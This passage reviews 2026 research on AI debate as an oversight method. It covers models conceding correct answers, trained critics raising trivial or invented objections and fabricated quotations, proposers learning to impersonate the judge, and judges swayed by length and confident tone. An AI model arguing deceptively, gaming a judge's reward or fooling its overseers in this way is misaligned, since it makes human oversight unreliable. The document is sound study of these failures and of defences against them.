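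Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report the two rates separately in *The Cost of Consensus*. They had ten copies of one small model answer, then revise their answers twice, each time after reading the other nine copies' reasoning. For comparison, they had ten copies revise their answers without seeing the others'.

| Model | Questions | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after discussion | Accuracy after revising alone |
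|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science and logic | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Science and logic | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and logic | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

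Discussion did worse than revising alone in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Persuasion probably wasn't the main cause of the 70% for Ministral on mathematics. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave the model reasoning about unrelated problems instead, its accuracy still fell from 48.3% to 31.3%, more than half of the fall seen with discussion. The ten copies also agreed with each other less after discussion than after revising alone, whereas they would probably have agreed more if the majority had been winning over the rest. A model of this size may lose track of its own calculation when its prompt fills up with others. The experimenters also cut each copy's reasoning to about 100 words before the other copies saw it.

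### One argument for a wrong answer

A simpler experiment better isolates the effect of an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for one of the wrong options and asked again. They generated these arguments by instructing a model to defend the wrong option. They presented each challenge only as reasoning that supported another choice, not as the view of an expert or an annoyed user.

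GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers when shown arguments it had written in another session. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Every model abandoned correct answers more often when told that the argument was its own earlier work, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

The rate varied widely by subject, averaging 20.9% across the models in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can verify an answer in mathematics, while other subjects leave more room for plausible arguments on both sides. If so, the mathematics experiments with trained debaters may understate how often an honest debater would give way on the less clear-cut questions that people would most want to use debate for.

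The models that were hardest to mislead were also the best at misleading others. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that fooled the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these, more than any other model. Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 69.4% of its correct answers when shown the selected arguments, up from 45.8% with the original ones. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the arguments were selected for their success with these same seven models. But training also selects arguments by their success, so an honest debater in training would face arguments more like the selected ones than the original ones.

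These figures have important limits. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the models couldn't work through the argument privately before answering. There was only one challenge, and no chance to reply to it. They also didn't test whether models that had answered wrongly would accept a good argument for the right answer, so a model that keeps 82% of its correct answers may be good at spotting bad arguments, or it may just tend to keep its answer whatever the argument.

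Giving way to an opponent isn't always a mistake. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) notes that when a model doesn't know the answer, following a confident claim is often right. An honest debater should be able to learn from its opponent, but it is hard to tell a good argument from a merely convincing one.

A model may judge arguments better when it isn't taking part in the debate. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models often defer to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick out the correct response if they see both side by side. So a model that judges well may still debate poorly. Letting a debater show both arguments to a fresh copy of itself before conceding anything might help, but it would not protect the debater from an argument whose flaw the copy also misses.

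### Why a contest is different from a discussion

In the discussion experiments, models are told to treat the others' reasoning as advice and update their answers, so a model that changes its answer is following instructions and loses nothing. In debate for oversight, a debater that concedes usually loses reward. The judge can also still reject a bad argument that one of the debaters has accepted, whereas a discussion is settled only by vote.

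*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) distinguishes how debaters and judges can fail by being too agreeable. A debater may abandon a correct answer to match someone else's wrong one, while a judge may repeat a polished or confident response that contains serious errors. A discussion followed by a vote risks only the first failure, but oversight by debate risks both. If the honest debater concedes, the judge sees two capable systems agree on a wrong answer and has even less reason to question it.

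Models that have to defend a side behave differently from models in a discussion. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Every debate has one winner, so the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end, after the models had read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence.

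Telling the models that they faced an identical opponent and had exactly a 50% chance of winning reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Their average confidence began at 50% and rose to 57.1%. Prasad and Nguyen compare this with earlier research on college debaters, whose average confidence was 65%.

These policy questions had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would stick to the truth. It does suggest that once a model has a side to defend, overconfidence may be a bigger problem than giving in. An overconfident debater can report its belief honestly and still give a bad probability. The logarithmic score penalises this as well as lying. A debater that says 83% when its real chance is 50% scores −0.98 on average, compared with −0.69 for saying 50%.

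Training can turn a debater that concedes too easily into one that concedes too rarely. Kenton and colleagues report that their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. Conceding less often to wrong solutions would have been an improvement, but the proposer was giving more correct solutions by then, so an honest critic should have conceded more often.

### Told to be honest, rewarded for winning

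Kenton and colleagues had tried to make their critic honest. Their usual instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It was to explain the decisive error if the solution was wrong and confirm the solution if it was right. The instructions described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the critic's role.

They also tried instructions that matched the reward, telling the critic to give the strongest evidence it could against the solution. If it couldn't find an error, it was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking rather than say the solution was correct, since it might have missed something.

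By the end of training, both critics were adversarial and raised trivial objections, despite their different instructions. Kenton and colleagues explain that the reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be honest.

An invented example shows how strong that pressure is. Suppose 75% of the solutions are correct. An honest critic confirms these, so all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer and the critic gets a reward of 0. On the other 25%, it explains the error, wins every vote, and gets 1. Its average reward is only 0.25, even though it made no mistakes. A second critic does equally well on the wrong solutions but also quibbles with the correct ones, winning an average of one vote in eight on those. Its average reward is about 0.34, so the algorithm will reinforce the quibbles. The honest critic's reward also falls as the proposer improves, because there are fewer real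 errors to find.

Under the same kind of pressure, proposers had learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. An instruction to be honest can therefore protect an honest debater only when honesty is rewarded about as much as the alternatives.

One change is to let the critic agree without losing. Elasky and colleagues did this in debates between already trained models, and critics rarely attacked correct answers on the puzzles. It may be harder to make this work during training. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, though they don't analyse why. A critic that can safely agree may have too little reason to search for errors.

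The comparison between the two prompts is fairly limited. Only one of the four main debate runs used different instructions for the critic, and the description of the critics' behaviour comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts. It also isn't clear whether the trained critic knew it was attacking a correct solution. It might have been lying, or it might have learned to look so hard for faults that it took trivial ones seriously.

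### Knowing the right verdict without being able to convince the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better. They stopped training the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers to set its reward. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right. In the other, it earned reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones.

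The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. But it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, even when its reward no longer favoured attacking everything.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give the critic a clear signal, or that the judge may have rarely changed its initial verdict. The second problem would slow learning considerably. Suppose the judge follows the critic on only ten of 100 solutions and decides the other 90 independently. If the critic's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its reward for classifying solutions rises by 30 percentage points, but its reward for convincing the judge rises by only three. Random variation in the judge's votes could easily hide a change that small.

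They also think that convincing a judge of the truth about a flawed solution is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Honest critics would then start at a disadvantage, because the dishonest methods would earn reward sooner.

Another possible explanation would connect this result to obfuscated arguments. A critic only has to know whether the final answer is right in order to classify a solution. It might solve the problem itself, get a different answer, and conclude that the solution is wrong without knowing which step failed. But it would probably have to find that step to convince a sceptical judge. The slow progress could therefore mean that the judge ignored good explanations, or that the critic had none to give.

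Kenton and colleagues did not study the critiques from this experiment in detail and leave the cause to future work. They also warn that the rewards in the two versions aren't directly comparable, because the tasks are different. To separate the explanations, researchers could have the critic mark the incorrect step and compare its choice with a mathematician's. If the critic usually marks the right step and the judge still accepts the solution, the problem is with the judge.

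Even a critic trained this way might argue dishonestly. The reward depends on whether the judge's verdict is true, even if the critic's reasons are false. If the critic recognises that a solution is wrong but can't find the error, it can invent one and earn the full reward if the judge believes it.

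## Do shorter critiques, more rounds or stronger judges help?

To stop critics from winning with invented errors, researchers have tried limiting how much the critic writes, letting the proposer reply, and using better judges. Most of the evidence comes from a few experiments in 2026, some of them preliminary.

### A limit on the critic's words

When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic soon won almost every debate. They attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to find longer text more convincing. In the main experiment, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic's instructions stated the limit, and its reward fell in proportion to how far it went over. The limit didn't apply to the proposer's solution or to either player's private reasoning, so the critic could still check a solution at length before writing.

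Such a limit might work partly because it stops the critic from piling up objections. Suppose a judge catches any one false objection 80% of the time. The chance that at least one gets past the judge is 20% if the critic makes one false objection, 49% if it makes three and 89% if it makes ten.

Training progressed similarly under all three word limits and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues report no runs with limits above 150 words and give no figures for the unlimited runs, so it isn't clear how quickly the problem grows as critiques get longer.

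The word limit also doesn't make the critic honest, because an invented quotation takes few words. The critic that invented quotations in front of the weakened judge had a word limit too.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough. OpenAI's team had a similar problem in 2019, when a 250-character limit left honest debaters little room to define their terms. The results don't show that critics did better with 150 words than with 50. But many errors in competition mathematics can be explained in a sentence or two, such as a missed case or a claimed minimum that no numbers reach. An error that depends on several earlier steps would need more room, and we can learn little from these experiments about how often a word limit would keep a critic from explaining one.

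People may also favour the longer argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Across all types of rewriting, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. For the lengthened arguments, the estimated shift was 11.1 points, but with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 22.3. These arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which might explain the effect instead of length. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary long-winded arguments may have less effect.

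### Letting the proposer reply

A proposer that can answer a critique has a chance to expose false claims in it. Kenton and colleagues tested this by giving the proposer a second turn after the critic. The reply made no difference in preliminary runs with the standard judge, but it helped with the weakened judge. Verdicts stayed most reliable with a critique and a reply, less so with only a critique, and least with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a reply it nearly matched what debate reached with the standard judge.

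The standard judge could work through the algebra itself, so it needed the proposer's reply less. The weakened judge relied on what the players told it, and the critic in its debates often made up quotations. A proposer can compare those quotations with what it wrote and point out the false ones.

But in its replies, the proposer learned to use bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge did pay more attention to the mathematics after a reply, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a tentative sign that the extra turn helped. Some of the benefit may still have come from the proposer matching the critic's tone. With a reply, the judge's verdicts still grew less reliable, at about the same rate as the standard judge's did without one, but from a lower starting point.

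Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies in debates between models that had already been trained. In the three pairings where debate helped, stopping after each side's opening statement left the judge's verdict the same as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so the critic's first message accounted for the whole benefit. Their critics could agree with a correct answer, which left proposers with fewer false objections to rebut. They also note that speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

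Adding a round can protect the proposer or help the critic, depending on who speaks last. In Kenton and colleagues' longer debates, the proposer had the final turn and could answer everything the critic had said. In the longer debates that Wells and colleagues ran, the critic had the final turn and learned to save its attack until then, when nobody could answer it.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

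Training a new pair of debaters for every change in the rules is expensive. Arcadia Alignment instead sampled many arguments from finished models and selected the ones that did best with the judge. This is called best-of-*n* selection, and the team used it as a rough substitute for training:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest debates, it also writes 20 replies to each critique.
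2. A weaker judge reads each exchange and says whether the solution is correct, answering only "yes" or "no". The score is the probability that the judge gives to "yes".
3. For each solution, the team calculates the average score when the critic draws *m* critiques at random and uses the most damaging one. An ordinary critic has *m* = 1, and an optimised critic has *m* = 10.
4. The proposer draws *n* solutions at random and submits the one with the highest score from step 3.
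5. The team checks how often the submitted solution is actually right.

The team doesn't have to make these draws. If it ranks *N* solutions from 1 (the lowest score) to *N* (the highest), the chance that the proposer submits the solution with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The team can therefore change how strongly it optimizes each player to win without generating anything new.

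In an invented example of what a critic adds, a judge reads two solutions with two critiques each. The wrong solution scores 0.85 after a weak critique and 0.20 after one that finds the error. The right solution scores 0.70 after one critique and 0.60 after the other.

| Solution | Score with no critic | Average score after a critique | Score after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
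| Right but plain | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, the proposer would submit the wrong solution. An ordinary critic is enough to make it submit the right one, so optimising the critic adds nothing. But if only one in ten ordinary critiques of the wrong solution found the error, that solution would score about 0.79 on average, and the proposer would choose it over the right one. Only an optimised critic would then change the proposer's choice.

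The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually didn't. They included programming problems, visual puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The judge had to assess the Lean proofs without running that check.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. The proposer was choosing solutions that looked right to this judge, which is a form of judge hacking. Adding a critic countered this on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

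Adding a reply further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles. On Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept the proofs. The team also tried replacing the debate with extra thinking by the proposer, up to the length of the longest exchange. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean.

Arcadia Alignment doesn't explain why replies did harm on Lean. The instructions may have contributed by forbidding the proposer to concede, even when its proof was wrong. If the critic said that a proof relied on a theorem missing from Lean's library, the proposer had to argue that the theorem existed. A judge can check a disputed square in a puzzle, but it can't easily check from memory whether a large library contains a theorem, so a false reply may sound as good as a true one.

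These results are suggestive at best because they come from only 28 questions in three subjects. The general pattern also held on another 30 questions, which the team picked at random from those Sonnet solved some of the time.

### A critic that learns or one that stays fixed

Arcadia Alignment found that optimising the critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three subjects, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Optimisation did seem to help on five of the ten programming problems, because the selected critiques were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and optimisation lowered accuracy.

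In one of the successful cases, a program had to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point in a network of arms around a hub. With two arms of one point each, the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 for this case and reported no fault. The selected critique gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge's score for the program fell to zero. The program is wrong, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step from the hub to the first point, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other point. So the critique led the judge to the correct verdict with an incorrect calculation. It was selected because the judge believed it, and a judge might believe an equally confident miscalculation about a correct program. At well over 150 words, the critique would also have broken Kenton and colleagues' limit.

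Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, infer from preliminary training runs that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In those runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic, and sometimes worse. They give few details of the runs, but several differences in design might explain the disagreement.

In training, the proposer can keep adapting to a fixed critic. If it finds a trick that the critic misses, it can use it on every question, as Kenton and colleagues' proposer did when it learned to impersonate the judge. Arcadia Alignment's proposer could only choose among 50 solutions to one question, all written before selection began, so a trick the original model rarely uses might not appear among them. The team suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one.

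Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic also benefited from averaging. Each solution's score was the average over 50 critiques, so one critique that missed an error had little effect. In Kenton and colleagues' main training method, each solution received only one critique, so the proposer would get an undeserved reward if the frozen critic missed the error. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post supports this explanation. It reports that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had little effect except in programming debates with replies.

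The instructions may also have mattered. Arcadia Alignment's critic was forbidden to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues' usual critic was told to confirm correct solutions and often conceded before training changed its behaviour. A frozen critic with those instructions would have kept conceding. To find out which difference matters, researchers could train a proposer against a frozen critic that isn't allowed to concede, and average several critiques of each solution.

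### Stronger judges and larger panels

A stronger judge seems to slow judge hacking without preventing it. Wells and colleagues found judge hacking with both of their judges, but it developed more slowly with the stronger one. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge made its verdicts much less reliable. In both experiments, the judge stayed the same while the critic kept learning what worked on it.

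A stronger judge may also need the critic less. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before answering, the only notable change was higher accuracy in the runs without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of making the judge's task easier without a critic, and both did worse than ordinary training. In the first, the judge picked the better of two solutions. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the proposer's reasoning.

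Another option is to use several judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

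When the researchers combined the human judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Increasing the panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

Taking a majority vote helps when the judges tend to be right and make different mistakes. If three judges make independent errors and each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right about 62% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more may change very little. A critic that has learned to fool one copy will probably fool the others.

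Carro and colleagues found that variety mattered more than numbers when AI judges discussed a debate before answering. Discussion among seven copies of one model slightly reduced accuracy, though the change could be due to chance. Discussion among seven judges drawn from five different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up their answers when they were right than when they were wrong, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. Requiring a uniform panel of three to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Nobody trained a critic against these panels, so a critic might still learn arguments that work on all five models.

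Better instructions might also help human judges. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to work through a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. They didn't test this, and people who notice physical evidence unprompted may just be better at solving mysteries.

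### Penalties and closing statements

Wells and colleagues propose penalizing spurious critiques in debate training, but no experiment has yet tested this, and it is hard to choose how large the penalty should be.

Suppose a critic earns 1 for convincing the judge, and a false objection succeeds 40% of the time. When it fails, the proposer shows that it is spurious half the time, which is 30% of all attempts. A penalty of 1.5 for objections shown to be spurious then makes the false objection unprofitable, with an average reward of 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. Now suppose a critic finds a real but subtle error, and the judge understands the objection only 30% of the time. If the judge wrongly rules half of the failed objections spurious, the average reward is 0.30 − 0.525 = −0.225, so the critic would do better to say nothing.

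In this example, the penalty discourages any objection that rarely convinces the judge, whether or not it is true. It would work better if true objections were harder for proposers to discredit than false ones. This condition is close to debate's original assumption that lies are easier to refute than the truth.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* left out an instruction for judges to punish every exposed lie as severely as possible, because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes and a judge may struggle to establish that a debater lied. The paper expects such a strict rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

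A separate model could check the critique, so that the decision wouldn't rest with a judge who already believed it. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training in mathematics has used a similar arrangement, with one model critiquing a proof and another critiquing the critique. The second model would need to be rewarded for accuracy, since rewarding it for discrediting the critic would only move the problem from the first model to the second.

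Wells and colleagues also proposed simultaneous closing statements. Elasky and colleagues already had debaters speak simultaneously in every round, as did Carro and colleagues, who cite earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second. But both studies used models whose training was finished, so no critic could learn to hold back its attack.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect of speaking order. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, they used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. The difference could be because the two stories where it spoke first were easier to solve.

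Simultaneous closings would still need a rule against new objections, or the critic could keep saving its attack for the end. Liu and colleagues' debates had a similar rule against new evidence in the final speeches. But a rule against new objections would stop an honest critic from raising a real error it found only at the end.
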